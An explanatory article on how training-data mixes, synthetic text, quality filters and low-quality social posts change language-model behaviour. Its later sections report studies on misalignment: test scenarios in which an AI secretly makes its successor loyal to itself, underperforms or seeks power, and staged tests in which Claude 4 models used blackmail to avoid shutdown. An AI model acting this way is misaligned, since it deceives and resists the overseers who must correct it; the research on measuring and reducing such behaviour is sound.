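# How changes in training data change the behaviour of generative models, and how to detect them

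## How training data shape what a model does

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or sound resembling the examples in its training data. The best-known kind, the large language model behind systems like ChatGPT, writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its answers come from its weights rather than from hand-written rules. The weights are billions of numbers that an automatic procedure adjusts while the model processes a very large body of text.

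Developers often replace their models, and they usually train the new version on different data, such as a more recent crawl of the web, more strictly filtered text, more code, or more text written by other models. These changes are deliberate, but they can also alter the model's behaviour in ways that nobody planned. For example, the model may start to overuse a phrase or agree too readily with its users.

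### Fitting the training mix

A training mix consists of the sources that a developer feeds to a model and the share of training tokens that each source supplies. The model reads a passage from the mix and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly, so that the token which did come next would get a higher probability on another try. Over trillions of tokens these adjustments lower an average penalty: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write this average, the cross-entropy loss, as

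$$\mathcal{L}(\hat{p}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}[-\log \hat{p}(x)]$$

where $p$ is the distribution of text in the training data, $\hat{p}$ is the model's own distribution, and $x$ is a piece of text from the data.

Suppose that in a training mix, "the cat sat on the" is followed by "mat" 70% of the time and "sofa" 30% of the time. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.611 (using natural logarithms). An even split gives a loss of 0.693, and putting 90% on "mat" and 10% on "sofa" gives 0.765. The loss is lowest when the probabilities match the frequencies in the mix, so training pushes the model towards those frequencies, regardless of whether the text is true or useful.

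Kalai and colleagues argue that a well-trained model should come close to those frequencies. If the loss would fall when the probabilities of all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability are multiplied by a constant, training has not yet reached a minimum, and further training should make the correction. In practice the match is only approximate, and it can weaken when the model generates text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains that errors accumulate during generation because the model continues from its own earlier tokens, whereas in training each prediction follows real text. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) also presents a worst-case bound under which even a small cross-entropy loss gives little control over what the model generates.

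### What each stage of training adds

Most developers train models in stages and change the data mix between them, but few publish the details. The Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text, up to 5.9 trillion tokens for Olmo 3. It gives the model its grammar, general knowledge and range of styles. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on a much smaller body of better or more specialised text. For Olmo 3, this is 100 billion tokens, much of it mathematics, code, and questions with answers. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training. Olmo 3 also has a stage of 50 or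 100 billion tokens, depending on model size, for handling long documents.

Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example prompts paired with the answers the model should give. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one better than the other. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a reward signal scores them, which makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. Post-training for the Olmo 3 family used about 45 billion tokens in total, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). That is less than 1% of all the tokens the smaller Olmo model was trained on. These tokens influence the final behaviour disproportionately because they come last and deal directly with how to answer.

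Pretraining can produce behaviours that developers usually teach in post-training, if the pretraining text contains enough examples of them. *It's All Training* (2026), by researchers at the company PleIAs and several universities, describes small models that went through a single stage of next-token training on text that already contained questions, reasoning and answers. After that stage, the models could follow instructions and answer multiple-choice questions. Two models of the same design, pretrained on web-derived or encyclopedic text, could not produce valid multiple-choice answers until the researchers gave them separate post-training.

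### Quality, composition and timeliness

Quality here means how informative and correct the text is, so a clear explanation of photosynthesis ranks above a page of repeated advertising links. Developers cannot read trillions of tokens, so they filter them with rules and classifiers. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They cut these to 38.8 billion using rules against spam, excessive symbols, internal repetition and similar problems, then to 9.7 billion by removing duplicates. A classifier then scored each remaining document by its resemblance to a set of good examples, which included plain-language answers to questions and collections of chatbot conversations. The highest-scoring documents can appear in the training mix several times. One illustration of the method drops the bottom 40% of documents and includes the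 top 5% seven times.

Such scores are a rough stand-in for quality. In *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue that an example's quality depends not on the text alone but on whether training on it improves a given model, at a given point in training, for a given purpose. They also cite a finding that rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reverses one popular classifier's label for about 7% of them, so the classifier responds partly to style. A model trained on correct text can still produce errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of birthday facts occur exactly once in the pretraining data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even when every date in the data is right. Real data also contain errors, and models reproduce some of them.

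The composition of a training mix is the set of sources it contains and the share each one supplies. In the Olmo 3 pretraining mix, web pages supply 76.1% of the tokens, academic documents 13.6%, code 6.9% and mathematical web pages 2.6%, while Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks together supply 0.04%. The developers chose these shares and repeated some data to reach them. The mix contains 409 billion tokens of code drawn from 137 billion available, so the average piece of code appears about three times. To set the shares, they trained many tiny models on different mixes, measured each on a set of tasks, and fitted equations that predict performance from the shares. The resulting mix depended on the tasks, and emphasising programming tasks produced a mix that favoured programming. A developer can also keep the subject the same and vary the kind of answer. In the data for *It's All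 Training*, 20% of the questions lead to a refusal, a correction or a hedged reply, because text in which every question gets a confident answer would train the model to always answer.

Timeliness concerns when the text was written, and it can differ between sources in the same mix. The web pages in Olmo 3's training data run to the end of December 2024, but the Wikipedia articles stop in March 2023 and the mathematical papers from the arXiv repository stop in April 2023. An event from the summer of 2024 could therefore appear in the web pages but not in the Wikipedia articles.

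### Synthetic data

Models now write a good deal of the text that other models train on. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) defines synthetic data as text from existing models or automated pipelines, and distinguishes two main ways of making it.

The first is to rewrite human text. Kang and colleagues prompted a model to restate Common Crawl documents, either in clear prose like Wikipedia's or as a question-and-answer conversation. The Olmo 3 team used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to turn posts and comments from academic Reddit forums into multiple-choice questions. Such text takes most of its facts from the human source and much of its wording and format from the generating model.

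The second way is to generate new text from no more than a topic or an outline. Kang and colleagues took keywords from web pages and had a model write textbook chapters on them, with definitions, worked examples and sometimes exercises. With this method, the generating model supplies the content as well as the wording, and there is no source document to correct it against.

Developers use synthetic text partly because good human text is finite, as Kang and colleagues point out. *It's All Training* adds that web crawls give developers little control over content and contain little explicit reasoning, and that some site owners now block the programs that collect them. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 17 trillion tokens. The company DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text for the model's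 training data, about 6.5 trillion of them rewritten web pages. In the Olmo 3 mid-training mix, sources labelled synthetic make up about 57.5% of the tokens. Synthetic text on this scale raises concerns about model collapse, a loss of rare content when models train on the output of earlier models.

### From a share of the mix to a rate in the output

A much simpler effect than collapse needs only one round of training. Suppose that a phrase occurs in 0.1% of human documents and in 5% of generated ones, and that a developer raises the generated share of the mix from zero to 30%. If the documents are of similar length, the phrase now occurs in

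$$0.7 \times 0.1\% + 0.3 \times 5\% = 1.57\%$$

of the mix, about sixteen times the old rate. A model that fitted the mix perfectly, and wrote documents at random from it, would use the phrase at that rate too. More generally, if generated text uses a phrase $k$ times as often as human text and makes up a share $g$ of the mix, the rate rises by a factor of $1 + g(k-1)$. With $k = 50$, as here, a generated share of only 2% is enough to double it.

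*Antislop* (2025) compared 2,000 pieces of fiction by Google's Gemma 3 12B with human writing and found the word sequence "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times as often in the model's fiction. If 1% of an otherwise human collection of stories came from a model with that ratio, the sequence would become about thirteen times as common. Other patterns are overused much less. Some models wrote sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as humans, and if their text made up 30% of the collection, such sentences would become 2.6 times as common.

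The rate that a user sees also depends on the prompt, which steers the model towards the part of the mix that resembles it. Suppose that the generated documents in the first example are mostly short stories, so that a request for a story is ten times as common in them as in the human documents. After such a request, the generated documents have an effective share of 81%, because $0.3 \times 10 / (0.3 \times 10 + 0.7) = 0.81$, and the expected rate of the phrase is about 4.1%. After a request that hardly ever occurs in the generated documents, the rate stays near 0.1%, so an average over all prompts can hide a large change on some of them.

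Prompt instructions are an unreliable way to reduce repetition. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that, in one setting, an instruction to avoid clichés raised the rate of repeated story openings from 32.5% to 53.8%.

Post-training can then raise or lower the rate. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues added documents that made up about 1% of the pretraining tokens, and found that later post-training weakened their effect on the model's choices but did not remove it. Stock phrases can also become less common from one generation of models to the next. *SlopBench* (2026) counts sixteen kinds of supposedly typical machine phrasing and finds that the median model's rate is no higher than the human rate for six of them, including three of the most famous. These counts come from finished models, so they cannot separate the effect of better pretraining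 text from that of post-training against the phrases.

### The rest of the system

A system's behaviour has changed if the distribution of its outputs for the same inputs differs between two versions or dates. A language model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so an unchanged system can give different answers to the same question. One odd reply is therefore weak evidence of a change, and establishing that the system has changed takes many replies and a statistical test.

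The definition also refers to a system because a product such as ChatGPT includes more than the model's weights. The provider usually places its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's message. Tice and colleagues tested models with and without a system prompt containing instructions to be helpful, honest and harmless. The prompt lowered the rate of harmful choices without any change to the weights.

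Sampling settings determine how the system picks a token from the model's probabilities. The most common setting is the temperature, $T$. The system raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to one. In the earlier example, the cat sits on the mat 70% of the time at $T = 1$, 84% of the time at $T = 0.5$, and almost always as $T$ approaches zero. A provider can therefore make common phrases more common by lowering the temperature, without any new training.

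Serving software runs the model on the provider's machines and can have bugs. To save memory, it may store the weights with fewer digits, which shifts the probabilities a little.

People outside the company that develops a model usually see only its output, so they can mistake a new system prompt, a lower temperature or a software fault for a new model. The developer can keep the instructions, settings and software fixed, swap one set of weights for another, and check whether the difference remains. If it does, the weights are responsible, but the cause could still be the pretraining text, the mid-training text or the post-training.

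## Low-quality text: continued training on popular short posts

One way to find out whether training text changes a model's behaviour is to train copies of a finished model on different text and keep everything else the same. Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) did this with posts from Twitter/X in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*. The title borrows a slang term for the effect of too much trivial online content on people. Copies trained on short, popular posts reasoned worse, coped worse with long texts and gave more harmful answers than copies trained on long posts that nobody had reacted to. The researchers first posted the paper in October 2025 and have since revised it, redefining the comparison group and reporting different headline numbers.

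### Two definitions of junk

The team drew on a million public posts from 2021 to 2023 and defined junk in two ways. Under the engagement definition, a junk post has fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. A control post has more than 100 tokens and no reactions. Only about 3% of posts are that popular, and only about 1% are that long. The control posts contained 1.22 million tokens, so the researchers sampled the same amount of junk. That is roughly as much text as ten novels, and less than a millionth of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

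Under the content definition, GPT-4o mini labelled each post as junk or high quality according to written criteria. Clickbait, conspiracy theories and boasts about exotic holidays counted as junk, while accurate and well-reasoned posts counted as high quality. Human annotators agreed with 76% of the labels in a sample. Each group also had 1.22 million tokens.

The experiment used four post-trained models: Llama 3 8B from Meta, and Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen3 4B from Alibaba. (The number before the "B" is how many billions of weights the model has.) Copies of each model went through continued pretraining, which uses the same next-token training as the original pretraining but on new text. Each copy made three passes over a mix of junk and control posts, with junk making up 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100%.

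Training an assistant on raw posts makes it worse at following instructions, which would spoil most tests. The researchers therefore gave every copy the same supervised fine-tuning afterwards, on 5,000 examples from the public Alpaca dataset. On one set of long-text tasks, Llama 3 8B scored 29.6 after training on pure junk and 71.8 after the fine-tuning was added.

### Results for Llama 3 8B

The table gives the results under the engagement definition. The "no posts" model received only the fine-tuning. ARC-Challenge consists of difficult grade-school science questions, used here with a prompt to think step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in long artificial texts, and word extraction is one of its tasks. For AdvBench, GPT-4o rated how harmful the model's answers to harmful requests were. The last two rows come from TRAIT, a multiple-choice personality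 test. Scores run from 0 to 100, and lower is better in the last three rows.

| Test | No posts | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, with reasoning | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| RULER, all tasks | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| RULER, word extraction | 91.8 | 83.7 | 83.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 52.3 |
| AdvBench risk | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
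| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 21.8 | 24.0 | 28.3 | 47.0 |

Reasoning gets worse with every increase in the junk share, which is good evidence that the junk has an effect. But with 20% junk the model scores almost the same as with none, so the experiment gives little reason to expect harm from a small share of such posts in a large training mix. The AdvBench risk rises sharply between 20% and 50% junk and then stays flat. Small differences deserve some caution, because the overall RULER score for the 50% mix is 80.0 in one of the paper's tables and 85.2 in another.

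The other three models changed in the same direction, but mostly by less. As the share of junk rose from 0% to 100%, their ARC-Challenge scores fell by 3.9 to 6.7 points. RULER scores fell by 20.2 points for the smallest model, 4.3 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.8 for Qwen3 4B. Xing and colleagues summarise the results with Hedges' g, which divides the average difference between junk and control by the spread of scores across models and corrects for the small sample. They report values above 0.3 for reasoning and long-text tasks, which is conventionally a small effect. The estimate is rough because it is based on only four models.

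Junk under the content definition did less damage. Pure junk lowered Llama's ARC-Challenge score from 76.6 to 67.7, but training on a mix with 20% high-quality posts gave a score of 77.6. The AdvBench risk was almost the same after pure junk (84.4) as after pure high-quality posts (83.8), and both were far above that of the model not trained on the posts (61.4).

### Skipped reasoning and partial recovery

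GPT-4o mini sorted the junk-trained Llama's errors on ARC-Challenge by type and found that the model had answered without reasoning in 74.8% of the 501 questions it got wrong. The gap between the junk-trained and control models was 14.9 points when the prompt asked for reasoning and 4.6 points when it did not. These results fit the account of training as matching the frequencies in the data mix. Under that account, a model trained on popular short posts reasons through problems less often because those posts rarely contain such reasoning.

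The posts' brevity is only part of the explanation. A copy trained on short posts of any popularity got 402 questions wrong and skipped the reasoning in 29.8% of those answers, or about 120. The copy trained on posts that were both short and popular made about 375 errors without reasoning.

The researchers then tested whether the model had lost an ability or only a habit. They showed the junk-trained Llama a critique of its answer and asked for a new one. When the model wrote the critique itself, its error rate rose. When GPT-4o mini wrote it, the skipping fell to about the normal level after six rounds and most of the decline disappeared. However, GPT-4o mini also corrected facts and logic, so some of the recovery came from those corrections. An earlier version submitted to ICLR 2026, *LLMs Can Get “Brain Rot”!*, reported that a critique by GPT-4o mini gave an improvement of only 1.1% and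 concluded that the damage was not superficial. The newer result makes that conclusion less secure.

More training repaired only part of the damage. The team increased the fine-tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which contain 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. In separate runs they continued pretraining on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Even the best results were still worse than those of the "no posts" model, though the gap narrowed from 20.0 to 17.3 points on ARC-Challenge, from 22.9 to 9 on RULER and from 27.4 to 17.4 on AdvBench. Long-text skills therefore recovered much better than reasoning. Some of the remaining gap on ARC-Challenge is not due to junk, since the control copy was also 5.1 points short. A few million tokens is very little compared with ordinary pretraining, so a longer repair might do more.

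### How much of the damage comes from junk

The control copies differ from the model that saw no posts, so continued training does some harm whatever the text. To help separate the causes, the revised paper adds two comparisons, with one copy of Llama 3 8B trained on C4 and another on randomly chosen posts, using the same number of tokens and the same fine-tuning.

| Test | No posts | C4 web pages | Long ignored posts | Random posts | Short popular posts |
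|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, with reasoning | 77.2 | 66.6 | 72.1 | 66.8 | 57.2 |
| RULER, all tasks | 93.9 | 90.3 | 89.7 | 76.4 | 71.0 |
| AdvBench risk | 61.4 | 75.2 | 68.0 | 83.1 | 88.8 |

Training on ordinary web pages (C4) lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 10.6 points, just over half of the 20.0-point drop from short popular posts. It also raised AdvBench risk by about half as much. On RULER, C4 did little harm, but random posts lowered the score by 17.5 points, compared with 22.9 for short popular posts. Most of the damage to long-text skills therefore comes from training on posts in general, half of which have no more than about 30 tokens. Short popular posts still did the most harm on every row, but comparing them with the official control group exaggerates how distinctive they are, because that group consists of exceptionally long posts.

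Length and popularity vary together in the main experiment, but further tests separated them. Training on short posts lowered the ARC-Challenge score by 10.0 points relative to long ones, and training on popular posts lowered it by 16.6 points relative to ignored ones. On AdvBench, short posts raised the risk by 28.6 points, compared with only 6.4 for popular posts.

Popular posts are on average about 10% longer than ignored posts. They make up 2.84% of the collection and 2.86% of its tokens, while ignored posts make up 42.68% and 38.99%. Something other than short length must therefore lower the reasoning score in the popularity test, but the experiment does not identify it. The short popular posts are angrier and more negative than the long ignored ones, and they refer to their authors more often. Xing and colleagues call these features potential mediators but do not claim to have shown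 that they cause the decline. They found that the junk group contains fewer duplicates than the control group and has a similarly varied vocabulary, so repetition is an unlikely cause.

The safety result depends heavily on which control posts the researchers choose. In the ICLR submission, control posts could have up to 500 reactions, and the control copy's AdvBench risk was 77.6. In the other version, control posts had to have no reactions, and the risk was 68.0. The junk copy scored 88.8 in both versions, so changing only the control group nearly doubled the apparent effect of junk, from 11.2 to 20.8 points. The reasoning gap shrank slightly because the control copy's ARC-Challenge score fell from 74.9 to 72.1.

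The damage also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. At ten times the usual rate, even the copy trained only on control posts fell to 40.3 on RULER, and the junk copy fell to 11.6. At a tenth of the usual rate, the control copy scored 91.9 and the junk copy scored 87.6. A developer who uses a low learning rate could therefore see much less damage from the same text.

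The personality scores are the weakest evidence. In TRAIT, the model chooses a response to a described situation, and we can infer little from that about how it would behave in a real conversation. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 39.7 after training on the control posts alone, slightly more than the further rise caused by junk. Qwen2.5 7B's score never exceeded 2.6 under the engagement definition. Qwen3 4B's score was 21.5 without posts and fell to 2.1 after training on only junk. If training on junk made models psychopathic in any general sense, these results should be more consistent.

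All this evidence comes from one platform and mainly from small models. The researchers also trained the much larger Llama 3 70B on junk, and its ARC-Challenge score without step-by-step prompting fell from 57.8 to 52.7. They report no control copy at that size, so part of the drop may come from continued training itself. Fortune (2025) noted that the study had not yet gone through peer review, and no other group seems to have published a replication so far.

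### Filtering text for quality

Developers try to get the opposite effect by selecting better text before pretraining, often with a quality classifier like the one that scored web pages for Olmo 3. *DataComp-LM* (2024), a project on building better training sets, used a program called fastText to train classifiers to distinguish good examples from ordinary web pages. The good examples included questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for plain-language explanations, each with its most upvoted answer.

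In a two-class version, fastText in effect learns a score $s_i$ for each word or pair of neighbouring words and averages the scores over the document:

$$P(\text{good}) = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of words and pairs in the document, and $\sigma$ turns the average into a probability between 0 and 1. A page gets a high score if its vocabulary resembles that of the good examples. The program cannot check whether an explanation is correct, and irrelevant features can affect its scores. *DataComp-LM* suggests that menus and other text repeated across a website may distort the scores unless the developer removes them first. The method is still effective and takes little compute. *GneissWeb* (2025), which describes a later training set, cites evidence that a fastText classifier trained on well-chosen examples can work better than asking a language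 model whether each document is helpful.

*The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) used a language model to produce the training examples instead. Llama 3 70B rated 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational quality, and the researchers trained a classifier to imitate the ratings. Running the classifier over FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens of web text, took 6,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s. It removed about 91% of the text, leaving a 1.3-trillion-token dataset called FineWeb-Edu. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did much better than models trained on FineWeb on ARC and on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects. They matched the final MMLU score of models trained on Matrix, another open dataset, with almost ten times fewer tokens.

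That is a large gain, but the filter selects text that resembles teaching material, and the tests resemble school exams. A good short story would probably get a low educational score. The result shows that educational pages are more useful per token for answering exam-style questions, but not that the other 91% would harm a model or that the filtered model is better at tasks such as writing dialogue.

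Filters can also change a training mix in ways their developers did not intend. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) found that a fastText classifier trained on the *DataComp-LM* pattern systematically marked down news articles. The likely reason is that its examples of good text were questions and answers, so it treated other formats as signs of low quality. The paper proposes a competing method, which gives its authors a reason to look for faults, but the explanation is plausible given the examples used.

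Suppose that news makes up 10% of a collection, and that a filter keeps 4% of the news and 10% of everything else. The share of news in the filtered text is then

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.04}{0.10 \times 0.04 + 0.90 \times 0.10} \approx 4.3\%$$

which is less than half of what it was. A model trained on the result would see less news writing and, in relative terms, more text in the format of the good examples, even though the developer only meant to remove bad pages.

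*GneissWeb* uses two fastText classifiers with different criteria for good text. One is the *DataComp-LM* classifier, and the other was trained on synthetic documents and on pages that a language model had rated as educational. A document can therefore score well in more than one way, although both classifiers give higher scores to explanatory writing. Developers can also remove whole topics, or have a model rewrite low-quality pages instead of discarding them.

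A text classifier would probably miss some of what made the Twitter/X posts harmful, because its input does not include how many people liked a post. In the ICLR submission, GPT-4o mini's quality labels had a correlation of 0.463 with post length but only 0.065 with popularity. Xing and colleagues therefore suggest also using engagement data to select social media text for continued pretraining.

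Filters from 2024 still influence new models. The training data for *EngGPT2* (2026) includes FineWeb-Edu text from web crawls between 2021 and 2025. It also includes FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages that a classifier selected for clear logic and step-by-step solutions.

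## Text about AI: one per cent of the training mix

Quality filters can change a training mix by accident, but a developer can also add or remove a subject on purpose. Tice and colleagues did this with text about AI. The web contains many stories, articles and research papers in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. A model trained on them may learn to associate AI with such conduct, and then behave that way when a prompt describes it as an AI assistant. The researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means conduct that goes against what developers or users intend.

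### Four models, one varied subject

The team trained four models, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of mid-training data. The unfiltered model got all of the text, and the filtered model got the text with most of the material about AI removed. The other two got the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the mix and showed AI systems acting badly in one case and well in the other.

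The keyword filter rejected any document that contained a term such as "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "large language models", or that combined a word like "robot" with one like "dangerous". It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data and 7.9% of the mid-training data, which the researchers replaced with repeated text from the remainder. They wanted the filter to catch all 230 of their labelled examples of machines or other non-human minds in conflict with people, and accepted many false positives to do so. As a result, the filter also removed harmless text about software, biology and military matters.

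The synthetic documents started from the test questions. Claude Opus 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, read material on AI safety and wrote 4,174 scenarios, each with a choice of two actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals the developers specified or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. Other scenarios concern flattery, deliberate underperformance and the pursuit of power. The bad option always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding a shutdown.

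Of these questions, 2,671 came from articles and podcast transcripts. For each one, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI chooses well and about as many in which it chooses badly. The documents included news stories, research papers and film plots. The remaining 1,503 questions came from textbook chapters, and the team generated no documents for them.

The added documents were one per cent of the training mix, but if everything the filter flagged was about AI, they made up about a tenth of the text on that subject. Their share of the text about AI systems facing a serious moral choice must have been far higher. As with the short stories in the earlier example of prompts and effective shares, the share of the relevant text matters more than the share of the whole mix.

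### Rates of misaligned choices

The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the misaligned action, averaged over four wordings of the prompt and both orders of the answers. The post-trained models had a system prompt describing them as helpful, honest and harmless. The last four rows are for models that received the synthetic documents only late in training.

| Model | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions, post-trained | Textbook questions, post-trained |
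|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| Filtered | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Bad examples throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Good examples throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Bad examples, mid-training only | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Good examples, mid-training only | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| Bad examples, after mid-training | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
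| Good examples, after mid-training | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

Before post-training, good examples cut the rate on the article questions from 45% to 9%, while filtering cut it only to 31%. Bad examples raised it to 51%, but the rate on the textbook questions stayed at 40%.

Picking answers at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% shows little preference either way. That model also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position, which pushes the average towards 50% when the order is reversed. The rise from 45% to 51% is therefore weak evidence that bad examples teach bad choices. The rates of 60% to 74% for models that saw the bad examples late are much stronger evidence, because they are well above chance.

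The effect of filtering is also hard to interpret. The filter removed neutral and favourable text about AI as well as hostile text, along with much unrelated text. On TRAIT, the personality test from the junk-text experiment, the filtered model's answers were closer to chance than the unfiltered model's and scored higher on undesirable traits. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had learned little about how an AI system should behave. The good examples supply that information, and they often describe an AI that considers the harmful action before rejecting it.

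### What survives post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations followed by preference training on about 270,000 pairs of answers. With the helpful-and-harmless prompt, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model given good examples throughout. The gap on the article questions narrowed from about 36 points to 24. The team later trained the models on another 728 million tokens of Python code and multiple-choice questions, and the rates barely changed.

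Surprisingly, the model given bad examples throughout chose the misaligned action only 21% of the time after post-training, less often than either the unfiltered or the filtered model. One possible explanation is that a model must learn what bad conduct looks like before post-training can teach it to avoid it. Tice and colleagues cite other work in which toxic text in pretraining made models easier to correct. But the models that saw the same kind of documents only late stayed at about 42%, above the unfiltered model, so the explanation could hold only for early or long exposure. The rate for the model given bad examples throughout also dropped sharply early in mid-training, although the share of bad documents had not changed. The researchers have no good explanation for this drop. They trained one model per recipe, so part of the result could be chance.

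### Why late text has so much influence

The models with documents only in mid-training started from the unfiltered model's pretraining checkpoint and were trained on about 500 million synthetic tokens, an eleventh of the number used for the other models. Before post-training, this produced the full effect of the good examples. After post-training, it produced about 80% of the reduction with the helpful-and-harmless prompt, but only about half without a system prompt. The rates without a system prompt were 24.2% for these models, 13.2% for good examples throughout and 34.9% for the unfiltered model.

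This is roughly what one would expect if training fits a model to its current data mix. The documents made up about 1% of the mid-training mix in both cases, so the billions of synthetic tokens in pretraining had mostly taught the model what it would have learned in mid-training anyway. In the versions trained after mid-training, the documents made up half of a final billion tokens, and those models changed most. Even mid-training may have included more of the documents than necessary, because the rates came close to their final values early in that stage. Early exposure does seem to make the effect last better through post-training, at least for the good examples.

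Adding data late in training is cheaper for a developer because it can reuse an existing model. Training one of these models from scratch took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $35,000. A small change to the last part of a training mix can also alter behaviour more than a larger change made earlier.

### Weaknesses of the test

As with TRAIT, a model's choices between written options reveal little about how it would act, for example during a long task with tools. The 6.9-billion-weight models were too weak for realistic tests on such tasks.

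The documents also closely matched the questions, and there were about 2,800 of them for each article question, so a model could learn something close to the expected answers. The textbook questions are a partial check, and the fall from 40% to 6% on them is impressive, but the same model wrote them in the same format and on similar themes. The effect was much smaller when the team instead used fiction about kind and loyal AI characters, including public-domain novels rewritten to contain an AI companion. The targeted documents also barely changed the models' general personality scores. These results suggest that the effect is fairly narrow.

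The 9% is also less remarkable when compared with other models. Olmo 2 7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on none of these documents and chose the misaligned action on 7.7% of the article questions with the same system prompt. Good examples improved a weak baseline, but other training recipes can produce a similar rate without them.

With the good examples, the average score on seven capability tests also fell, from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout training and to 47% when they appeared late. Some individual scores fell further, such as ARC-Easy, a set of simpler science questions, which dropped from 85% to 74%. Without repeated runs, it is unclear how much of this comes from the documents and how much from ordinary variation between models.

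### Tests by other groups

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a partial replication on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of the good documents, another on the same amount of the bad ones, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning problems, without any safety training.

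On the original two-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On seven chat-based tests, the good and bad documents mostly led to similar scores, and both copies did at least as well as the one that had seen neither. The exceptions were a scenario that tempts the model to commit blackmail, where good documents gave better results, and a test of concern for human well-being, where bad documents did. Average scores on tests with tools and longer tasks did not differ significantly. OpenAI suggests that reading about AI misconduct of any kind may make the subject more prominent to the model, which would help later training.

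This result favours a view some sceptics already held. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* had argued that pretraining is a minority influence on a model's behaviour. It pointed out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the assistant its post-training aimed for rather than a science-fiction villain. But the replication used only one kind of document, and its authors acknowledge that 340 million tokens may have been too few.

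Anthropic had more success with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes used blackmail to avoid being shut down in a staged scenario. They concluded that the models' safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, and that in situations it did not cover, the models fell back on what they had learned about AI characters in pretraining. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

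The team then trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how the model should behave, and on fictional stories about AI systems with good judgement. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller model, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Anthropic has used these techniques in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, alongside other changes to training, so the behaviour of those models cannot show how much the documents contributed.

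Chat data worked at least as well in the same study. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three staged tests. Training on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises users on ethical dilemmas reduced this to about 1%. The most important step in producing these conversations was having Claude rewrite each answer to match the constitution more closely; without that step, the rate was 19%.

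Documents may matter most when post-training leaves a choice open. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications of good behaviour, then fine-tuned them identically, and found that the models could adopt different values. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examines how fragile this effect is in models of up to 110 billion weights.

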